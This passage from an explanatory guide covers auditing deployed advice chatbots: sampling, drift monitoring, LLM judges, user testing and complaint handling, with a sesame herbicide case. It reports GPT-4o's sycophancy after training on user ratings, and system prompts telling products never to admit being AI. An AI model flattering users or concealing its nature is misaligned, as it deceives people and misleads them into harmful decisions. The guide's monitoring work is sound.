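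| 5 | Planned monitoring for a wider release | Not started |

The stage 4 error rate is 0.90%, and the large sample makes this estimate fairly precise, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 1.2%. Most of the errors were small factual slips, oversimplifications or unclear advice. This error rate is good for a chatbot with a narrow educational role, but it applies only to people already following the app's sexual wellness programme and probably wouldn't hold for a chatbot that people ask about symptoms.

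The evidence on serious harm is weaker. The team had set a limit of 0.02% for answers that could cause major harm, and clinicians found none in 5,195 conversations. But a sample of that size can only rule out a rate above about 0.06%, three times the limit. Showing that the chatbot met the limit would take about 15,000 conversations with no such answers.

The Critic was less useful than stage 1 had suggested. It caught nearly all the bad answers that staff had written, but in real conversations it missed some inaccurate or potentially unsafe answers that clinicians noticed. McGee and colleagues concluded that clinicians had to remain central to the monitoring. They had planned to review a random 5% of conversations each week, up to a maximum of 50. In a busy service, the cap would limit the sample more than the percentage would. At 50 conversations a week, reviewers would need more than a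 year without finding a problem to rule out a problem rate above 0.1%.

In a German study, *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026) audited jAImes, a public chatbot about Parkinson's disease, over its first 129 days. Software rated all 2,035 conversations, 1,803 of them as good. Experts examined 45 flagged conversations and confirmed critical errors in five. Clinicians then read 100 random conversations from the "good" group and found critical errors in four, which the software had missed.

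A rate of four in 100 implies about 70 "good" conversations with a critical error in the whole group, although the interval of 1.6% to 9.8% allows anything from about 30 to 180. So the flagged conversations probably contained only a small share of the critical errors. The confirmed critical errors included an unsuitable drug recommendation and a failure to trigger the emergency response when a user mentioned suicidal thoughts. A team that has time to read only 100 conversations should take at least some of them from those its software did not flag.

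### Dividing the work in AISPA

Automated checks can still save experts time if people look for what the software missed. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, used this approach to audit system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. They collected the prompts of 88 commercial products from public repositories of leaked or published prompts and worked in three rounds:

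1. A language model split each prompt into separate instructions and suggested which ones protected users and which worked against them. Its job was to miss as little as possible.
2. Six trained annotators checked the suggestions against the text, rejected those with too little support and added instructions the model had missed.
3. Three experts settled the remaining cases. They called an instruction problematic only if all three agreed.

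The experts ended up with 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones, and set aside 44 as unclear. About 39% of the products had at least one problematic instruction, such as an order never to admit to being an AI.

An audit of answers could divide the work the same way. A model could pick out every dose, date and product name, trained assistants could compare them with the sources, and agronomists could judge the doubtful ones. But the assistants would also have to search for errors in answers the model hadn't marked, or the audit would repeat the problem with jAImes.

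The unanimity rule shouldn't be used in safety audits. Lin and colleagues chose it because a false accusation could damage a product's reputation. In a safety audit, dismissing a real danger is the worse mistake, so one expert's finding of a severe error should stand until a third expert has reviewed it, as in release testing.

AISPA examines instructions rather than answers, so it can't show how often a product gives bad advice, but it can reveal things that are hard to see in any single answer. For example, if a farm adviser's prompt favours a sponsor's fertiliser, each recommendation may look reasonable, and only the prompt shows why the same brand keeps appearing. Auditors should read the prompt as well as the sample of answers.

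### What transcripts leave out

A transcript shows what the adviser wrote, but not whether the farmer understood the advice, could afford to follow it or did follow it. If the log stores only the translated text, auditors who speak the farmer's language should also listen to some of the original recordings to catch speech recognition errors.

A single conversation can also be misleading. Stamatis and colleagues counted three cases in which a user mentioned self-harm and Ash didn't offer crisis resources when it should have. One of these users had received them a week earlier and got them again three days later, and she commented that the conversation had made the urge go away. It was right to count this as a failure under the written protocol, but someone who read only that transcript would have had a poor idea of what happened to her.

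Earlier conversations can also change what a message means. Another Ash user had set up a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in code, the safety software didn't react. An auditor who saw only that conversation might have missed the risk too.

For questions like the cassava example, farmers can supply some of the missing information. An agronomist could visit or call ten of the farmers in each month's sample and ask what they did with the advice. Ten farmers are too few for a reliable rate, and those who agree to talk may differ from those who don't, but the conversations can reveal problems that don't appear in the logs.

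### Telling drift from chance

The error rate can change even if the team changes nothing, because farmers ask different questions each season, documents go out of date and suppliers update their models. But much of the month-to-month variation is chance. If the agronomists find six errors in 400 answers in June and 12 in July, the difference may be chance, since a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 15% of the time even if the underlying error rate had stayed the same.

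Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. A team that tests for a change every month at the usual 5% level has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Automated monitoring often tests again after every new score, which raises the risk further. When Li (2026) simulated this practice in *Who Drifted*, 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed produced false alarms. Li recommends tests designed for continuous checking, which keep the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often the team checks.

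If an LLM judge does the monitoring, a fall in the score may also mean that the judge has changed. Li's solution is to have the current judge keep rescoring a fixed set of old answers with expert labels. The adviser can't affect these answers, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. In Li's experiments, this method correctly identified a switch to a new version of the judge in all 60 runs. The study is a single-author preprint that tested only two real changes to the judge, but a basic version of the check costs very little. The farm team could keep 200 labelled answers from its first audit and have the judge rescore them every week.

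Error rates can also change on only some topics. If errors on high-risk topics doubled from 5% to 10%, the farm adviser's overall rate would rise only from 1.2% to 1.45%, and nobody would notice. In Li's tests, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to a single topic, but a monitor that tracked topics separately sometimes did. The team should therefore compare each stratum with its own earlier results.

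### Privacy

Auditors read things that people may have told nobody else. The team should tell users that experts may read their conversations, remove names and phone numbers before the audit, and limit who can open the files. Even then, a farmer's voice, village and unusual crop may be enough to identify her. But if the team removed the village, the agronomist couldn't judge whether the advice suited the local soil.

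Full anonymity also makes it impossible to follow up with a user. The operators of jAImes store no direct identifiers, so nobody could contact the user with suicidal thoughts whom the audit uncovered. Lange and colleagues reconsidered this design and kept it because people disclose more when they are anonymous, which is a defensible choice for a health information service. A farm adviser that already has its users' phone numbers could keep them in a separate file and let one named person look up a number only after a severe error. That person could then warn the farmer about a dangerous dose, and the auditors would never see who she is.

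### Internal and independent auditors

Internal auditors have the logs and know the service, but they have reasons to want a good result. Eight of the Flo Health study's nine authors hold equity in the company, and Slingshot AI staff led the audit of Ash. Both papers report unflattering details, such as the Critic's misses, so there is no sign that either team hid bad news. But many audit decisions are judgement calls, such as whether an incomplete answer counts as wrong, and wanting a good result could affect them.

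An independent auditor has less to gain from a favourable result, but she often can't get the logs. She can use simulated users instead, as in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), where a model played 30 kinds of vulnerable user in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Simulation is a good way to compare products or look for dangerous behaviour, but it can't show how often a service makes mistakes in ordinary use, because the auditor chooses who the users are and what they want.

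The jAImes audit is a workable compromise. The system's developer and the president of the foundation that commissioned it co-wrote the audit, but only clinicians with no ties to either could decide whether an error was critical. The farm team could run its own monthly audit and have an outside agronomist relabel 100 of the answers every quarter. The agronomist should draw the sample from the full log herself, because the team could influence the result by choosing which answers she sees, even if it changed no labels.

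### Reporting the results and acting on them

The audit report should give the number of errors and answers as well as the percentage, with an interval for each stratum. It should include the definitions, the sampling method, how often the experts agreed, and the exact versions of the adviser and any judge. "Six of 400 answers were wrong, so the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 3.2%" is harder to misread than "98.5% accurate".

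The team should decide beforehand how to respond to each result. If the whole interval is above the limit for a topic, the adviser stops answering questions on that topic. If the interval includes the limit, the agronomists label more answers from the next period, and experts approve answers on high-risk topics in the meantime. After a single severe error, the team suspends the topic while someone finds the cause.

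Each error in a simple sample of 400 represents about 50 in the month's log, so correcting one answer isn't enough. If the adviser recommended a withdrawn herbicide because of an old manual, the team should remove the manual and search the log for every other answer that used it. Lange and colleagues sort critical errors by cause, so that a gap in the documents leads to new documents and a missed emergency leads to a check of the emergency procedure. But their software rated the conversations only after the 129-day period, and the operators revised the crisis procedure later still. A suicidal user can't wait for a quarterly audit, so any service that may hear from one needs daily automated checks and a person on duty to act on the results.

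## Testing with users and acting on their feedback

Users can make poor decisions even when experts have approved every answer. A farmer, for example, may leave out an important fact or misunderstand the reply. A team therefore also has to test the adviser with users and find out what they do afterwards.

### Good models, poor decisions

In a randomised trial led by Andrew Bean at Oxford, nearly 1,300 people in Britain worked through medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do next. Some used a language model, while the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

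The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters story, reports these results:

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. They scored about 60 points lower than the models alone at identifying the condition. The gap for choosing an action was only about 12 points, because the models were often wrong about how urgent a case was. Better communication alone would therefore have left many people with the wrong advice about whether to go to hospital.

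About half the mistakes seemed to start with what users typed, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but didn't fully describe their severity, location and frequency. The model suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones. In another scenario, involving bleeding on the brain, a participant who described the "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, while someone with the same symptoms who called the headache "terrible" was told to lie down in a dark room.

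The models made mistakes too, and one gave an emergency number with too few digits. Their answers often mixed good and bad advice, and users struggled to tell them apart. An expert who marks each statement separately might give such an answer a decent score, even though the user has to pick one thing to do and may pick the bad advice.

Bean thinks it is partly the model's job to ask the right questions, as a doctor would. OpenAI told the reporters that its current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the version in the trial, which it has since phased out. So the trial's percentages are out of date, but more follow-up questions don't prove that users now make better decisions. The trial also used invented scenarios, and people may describe their own pain differently.

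Newer evidence suggests that models still misjudge urgency. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites an evaluation on written cases in which ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) adds that in borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendations shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms. These tests involved no real users, so they probably miss the errors that occur when users ask incomplete questions.

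Chatbots may work better when given a more modest task, such as helping people prepare for a medical appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 American adults in Google's health app. It compared a chatbot given minimal instructions with two versions that guided users through this preparation. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more complete, better suited to each patient, and about as safe. Users of the guided versions more often felt prepared, but they answered the survey straight after the conversation, so the results don't show whether their appointments went better.

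### Running a user test

A team can begin by watching a few people use the service. If a problem affects one user in five, ten sessions have about an 89% chance of revealing it. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes how IFPRI and Digital Green use this approach for FarmerChat in India and Kenya. Researchers observe farmers and extension agents in the field, run focus groups and look at usage data. Reviewers check whether farmers could follow the advice with the money, labour and inputs they have.

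Viswanathan, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Layer*, took a similar approach with NurtureBot, a wellbeing chatbot for new parents. The first version scored 85.4 out of 100 for usability, above the benchmark of 68, but the 32 parents who tried it still revealed seven main problems. The parents then rewrote the chatbot's replies. A later version scored 91.3 with 46 new parents, though part of the rise may come from the change of group. The parents also all had children aged five or six and were acting out an earlier stage of their lives, so an exhausted parent with a newborn might be less patient with the chatbot than they were.

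After fixing the obvious problems, the team should measure the decisions people make after using the adviser. To test a farming adviser, the team could give each farmer a card describing a field. One group asks the adviser about the field in their own words, on the kind of phone they normally use, while a second group consults its usual sources, such as neighbours and the local shop. Each farmer then says what they would do. Agronomists list the acceptable decisions beforehand, including "ask an extension officer first" where that is sensible.

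With about 170 farmers in each group, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in good decisions from 45% to 60%. Detecting a rise to 55% would take about 390 per group. The agronomists should also record whether each bad decision arose because the farmer omitted a fact, the adviser failed to ask a necessary question, the advice was wrong, or the farmer misunderstood it, so that the team knows what to change.

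### What 824 farmers said

The research firm 60 Decibels surveyed 824 users of the five AIEP advisers by phone in the first half of 2025. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI*, report an average net promoter score of 60. Users rate how likely they are to recommend a service from 0 to 10, and the score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. The firm's benchmarks for digital farm services are 46 worldwide, 40 in Bihar and 26 in Kenya.

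This is a good result, especially as women gave higher scores than men. But farmers can like a service even if they can't always understand its advice or afford to follow it. A third of the farmers said the information wasn't easy to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to say so. Half of those who hadn't acted on the advice blamed a lack of money or unavailable inputs.

The sample probably makes the services look easier to use than they are. About 30% of respondents had a degree or similar qualification, a higher share than among smallholders generally, and 78% had a smartphone. Suppose 20% of the graduates and 39% of the other respondents found the information hard to understand, which would match the overall figure of 33%. If only 5% of the farmers a service hopes to reach are graduates, about 38% of those farmers would find the information hard to understand. A team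 should report results by education, language and type of phone, and weight them to match its intended users.

The survey also missed people who had forgotten the service. The firm chose numbers at random from the advisers' contact lists, and many of the people it called didn't recall using the advisers. They may have had the least reason to remember the service.

### Trials that measure what happened next

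User satisfaction is weak evidence that an adviser improves yields. Collis and colleagues mention Virtual Agronomist, an adviser whose users reported average yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of other farmers. But farmers who take up an app may already have better land or more money, so a trial should assign access at random.

A trial of this kind is under way for FarmerChat in Nakuru County, Kenya, and runs until March 2027. Abate et al. (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, divide 600 villages into four groups that get the app, a motivational video, both or neither. They assign whole villages because farmers share advice with their neighbours. The main outcomes are the use of advice, the adoption of good practices and farmers' say in decisions, and the secondary outcomes are yields and income. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders*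 describes another Kenyan project, which will run a pilot until January 2027 and then a full trial.

Evidence on users' health is just as limited. *Feasibility of a generative AI chatbot to support breastfeeding* found that 13 Brazilian mothers felt more confident after using a chatbot for 15 days, but it had no comparison group. Penda's trial of AI Consult measured treatment failures, but clinicians, not patients, used the tool. In legal and benefits advice, the closest evidence on client outcomes comes from Caddy's early results, which included a reported increase in resolved client problems. Caddy also works through a human adviser.

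*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports the most informative completed trial, which tested business advice for small firms in Kenya. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, half of 640 entrepreneurs got an assistant built on GPT-4 and the others got standard training guides. The assistant had no clear average effect on revenue and profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

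The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so an expert audit would probably have rated their answers about the same. Their results seem to have differed because they carried out different suggestions. The assistant gave three to five recommendations per question, so weaker users had to choose among them even though they were the least able to choose well. Farm and health advisers could have the same problem. A team should test whether weaker users do better with one recommendation and a reason for it, and report those users' results separately from the average.

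### What each kind of feedback reveals

Trials are too slow and expensive for everyday use, so a live service also needs feedback. FarmerChat has two levels of rating: a quick thumbs up or down, and a star rating with reasons such as "incomplete" or "irrelevant" and a space for comments. Users' behavior is another source of feedback.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Who is missing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
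| Rating | Whether the answer was clear and welcome | People who never rate | Seconds |
| Rewording the question | A misheard question or an answer that missed the point | People who give up after one try | Minutes |
| Abandonment | Confusion, slow replies or fear of call charges | People who stay and get bad advice | Minutes to weeks |
| Complaint | Harm or expense serious enough to report | People who don't blame the advice or don't know where to complain | Days to months |
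| Reported outcome | Whether the user followed the advice, and what happened | People the team can't reach | Weeks to a full season |

A user rewording their question is usually the best early warning that the answer didn't help, because the user doesn't have to fill anything in. But family members often share a phone, so two similar questions may come from two people.

Abandonment is harder to interpret, because users also leave when they have their answer. Most people stop using health apps quickly. Viswanathan and colleagues cite a study of 93 such apps in which the median share of users still active after 30 days was 3.3%. Analysts who count only finished conversations also miss the people who left. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 completed sessions with a symptom checker. The records include what users said they intended to do,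 but not whether they did it.

User ratings reveal few errors. Suppose an adviser gives 300 wrong answers a month, 5% of users leave a rating, and a quarter of those who got a wrong answer notice. The team would get about four useful thumbs-down ratings, mixed with complaints about slow replies and unwelcome news. Experts should read the answers that users rated thumbs-down, but a lack of complaints about a topic is weak evidence that the adviser's answers on it are safe.

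### What users can judge

Users are the best judges of whether they understood an answer and could follow it, but not of whether it was correct, since they didn't know the answer when they asked.

Sometimes the result gives a user evidence about the advice. Mint's *A tale of two AIs* describes Vitthaldas Asawa, a sugarcane grower in Maharashtra who found red dots on his crop. A government app recommended mixing 25 grams of chemical in 10 litres of water, while the local shop recommended 50. He tried the lower dose, it worked, and he saved at least 2,000 rupees an acre. He can judge the saving reliably, but he can't tell from one field whether the dots would have faded anyway or whether the lower dose would work next year.

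Users' trust is also a poor guide to whether advice is correct. In the FarmerChat tests, farmers trusted advice more when it matched their experience and what other advisers had told them. This helps when the familiar advice is right, but it makes outdated recommendations hard to replace. In Ghana, *Pezego-HITL* (2026) surveyed 36 farmers, who said they trusted a diagnosis more if an extension officer had verified it. Most also estimated that the tool had saved most of their crop. The paper treats these answers as proof of the method's value, but nobody measured the harvests, and farmers can't see how carefully an officer checked the diagnosis.

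A feedback form should ask questions that users can answer. "Did you understand what to do?" and "Could you get what you needed?" are better than "Was this correct?" A few weeks later, the team can ask "What did you do, and what happened?" and have an agronomist interpret the reply.

### What happens when a model trains on approval

Developers may want to train the adviser on user ratings because they are plentiful and easy to collect. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT in an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI soon withdrew it.

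OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account, it described adding a reward signal (a score used in training) based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

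An example with assumed scores shows how a small change in weighting can do this. Suppose a farmer has already decided to spray, and the honest answer is that she should wait, while a flattering answer would be praise for her plan. Experts score the honest answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.6, while users score the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
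|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 43% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Training favours the honest answer below about 43% and the flattering one above it, even though people's opinions of both answers stay the same. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it uses, and real training involves many more signals.

OpenAI also had warnings before the launch. It asks experienced staff to try each new model informally, in what it calls "vibe checks" (Willison, 2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because a small group of users had rated it well. The testers' instructions covered tone and style but didn't mention sycophancy. Good user ratings could easily outweigh an agronomist's vague objection that an adviser has become "too agreeable" in the same way.

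She needs a test that quantifies this impression. The team can ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's preference, such as "I've already bought the herbicide, so I'll spray today." Experts then count how often adding the preference changes the recommendation. This would catch failures like the shift in ChatGPT Health's advice when relatives played down symptoms, although nothing connects that failure to training on ratings.

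OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is an improvement, especially for advice whose results appear within weeks, but a user can stay satisfied for a long time with an adviser that gives dangerous advice on one rare question. It is safer to use bad ratings to choose which answers experts review, and to train only on the experts' corrections. Good ratings can still help the team choose between two wordings that experts have already approved.

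### One complaint from start to finish

Wu, a 67-year-old farmer in Anhui, China, had used an AI app for more than a year and had gradually come to trust it. On 10 July 2026 it gave him a plan for spraying his sesame by drone to kill weeds and insects. He sprayed 150 mu, about 10 hectares, and the seedlings started dying the next day. The Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), says one of the herbicides was fomesafen, which is used on soybeans and kills sesame if sprayed over the whole field. IBTimes UK's *Farmer Follows AI App's Pesticide Advice* puts the loss at about $22,200.

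Wu had never noticed the line in small print at the top of the conversation warning that AI answers could be wrong. Customer service told reporters that the app had no knowledge base of its own and drew on public web pages. It said staff would look for the page responsible and log Wu's complaint. The reporter had received no further reply by publication. IBTimes UK's *China Farmer Reportedly Loses Nearly 25 Acres of Sesame* adds that the company promised to review how the tool produces crop advice.

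Suppose instead that the complaint had reached a farm adviser with agronomists on its staff. It would go through these steps:

1. **Rate the severity.** A dead crop is on the list of severe errors, so the person on duty suspends herbicide advice for sesame within the hour, before anyone has confirmed the cause. A wrong telephone number can wait until the next day, and a confusing sentence until the next round of edits. She also saves the conversation, the sources and the model version.
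2. **Warn others.** She searches the log for anyone who received similar advice and tells them not to spray. Wu's crop began to fail within a day, so this can't wait for a full diagnosis.
3. **Find the cause.** An agronomist and a developer work through the table below.
4. **Repair and test.** They fix the cause, add the case to the test set and rerun all the tests.
5. **Send the correction.** The team tells affected users what was wrong and what to do now, and tells Wu what it found.

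| Cause | How to recognise it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing source | No document covers this herbicide on sesame | Find, vet and add one |
| Bad retrieval | The document exists, but the search missed it. The model answers correctly when given it | Change how the system splits, labels or searches documents |
| Model error | The model had the right passage and contradicted it | Change the instructions, check drafts separately or replace the model |
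| Wrong scope | The right answer depends on facts that only a person can establish | Send such questions to an expert |

The team should first read or listen to the original question, because a transcription error can look like any of these causes. Several causes can apply at once. Wu's app, for example, had no vetted source, and it went beyond any sensible scope by designing a spraying plan for a whole farm without an expert's approval, so blocking one bad web page would fix neither problem.

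The best fix is a table of the products permitted on each crop. Ordinary software can compare every product in a draft with the table and block any that isn't listed for sesame. This check doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, but the table must be reliable and the software must recognise brand names. The table should also record how each product may be applied, because a technician told the Chinese reporters that fomesafen is safe on some other crops only with targeted spraying.

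When Wu asked the app what had gone wrong, it named fomesafen. A second request to the model before he sprayed, asking whether any product in the plan could harm sesame, might therefore have caught the mistake. But the app already had the information that the crop had died, and a model asked to explain a crop failure may name a product even when the plan was safe. The team would also have to test the check on safe plans.

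The new test case keeps Wu's wording. The agronomist adds similar requests for other sensitive crops, along with a question about fomesafen on soybeans, which the adviser should still answer. Without the soybean question, the developers could pass the test by refusing every question about herbicides. Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the team should ask each severe case many times. If the error still occurs in 10% of replies, one attempt will miss it 90% of the time, but 30 attempts will all miss it about 4% of the time.

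When a service sends a correction to another farmer, it should name the crop and the product, say whether it is still safe to act, and give the phone number of someone who can help. "We have updated our guidance" would be useless to her. Collis and colleagues found that farmers often pass advice on to other farmers, so the service should also ask her to tell anyone she shared the original advice with. They also describe one service that repeated its text messages because people shared phones and missed the first one. A service that keeps no contact details can show a notice only to users who come back, and may need radio or extension officers to reach the rest.

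### When the supplier changes the model

A repair that works on one model may fail on its replacement. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* lists version control among the essentials for institutions that deploy chatbots. If the supplier allows it, the team should stay on one exact version until the team is ready to switch.

Gooey.ai, a technology company in the AIEP project, keeps a set of questions with approved answers to compare new models. A team can run the old and new models on such a set and look at the questions where the result changed. Suppose the new model fixes nine of 200 answers and gets four wrong that the old model got right. This difference could be chance, because if the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 27% of the time. And if one of those four wrong answers recommends fomesafen for sesame, the new model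 fails under the rule on severe errors.

After switching to a new model, the team should rerun the severe cases from past complaints, the paired questions for sycophancy and some recorded phone calls. It also has to recheck the software that sorts questions and any LLM judge that uses the same model. Instructions written to correct the old model's habits may cause trouble in the new one. For example, if the new model already asks enough questions, an instruction to "always ask for more details" could make it so tiresome that farmers hang up. Developers can test this by removing such instructions one at a time.

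A few users should try the new version before everyone gets it, since a model that scores better with experts may write longer answers or ask harder questions. The team can then release it to a small share of traffic and have experts read those answers, while keeping the old version ready to restore. If the supplier is about to withdraw the old model and the new one still fails on herbicides, the team should launch the new one without that topic and send herbicide questions to an agronomist.
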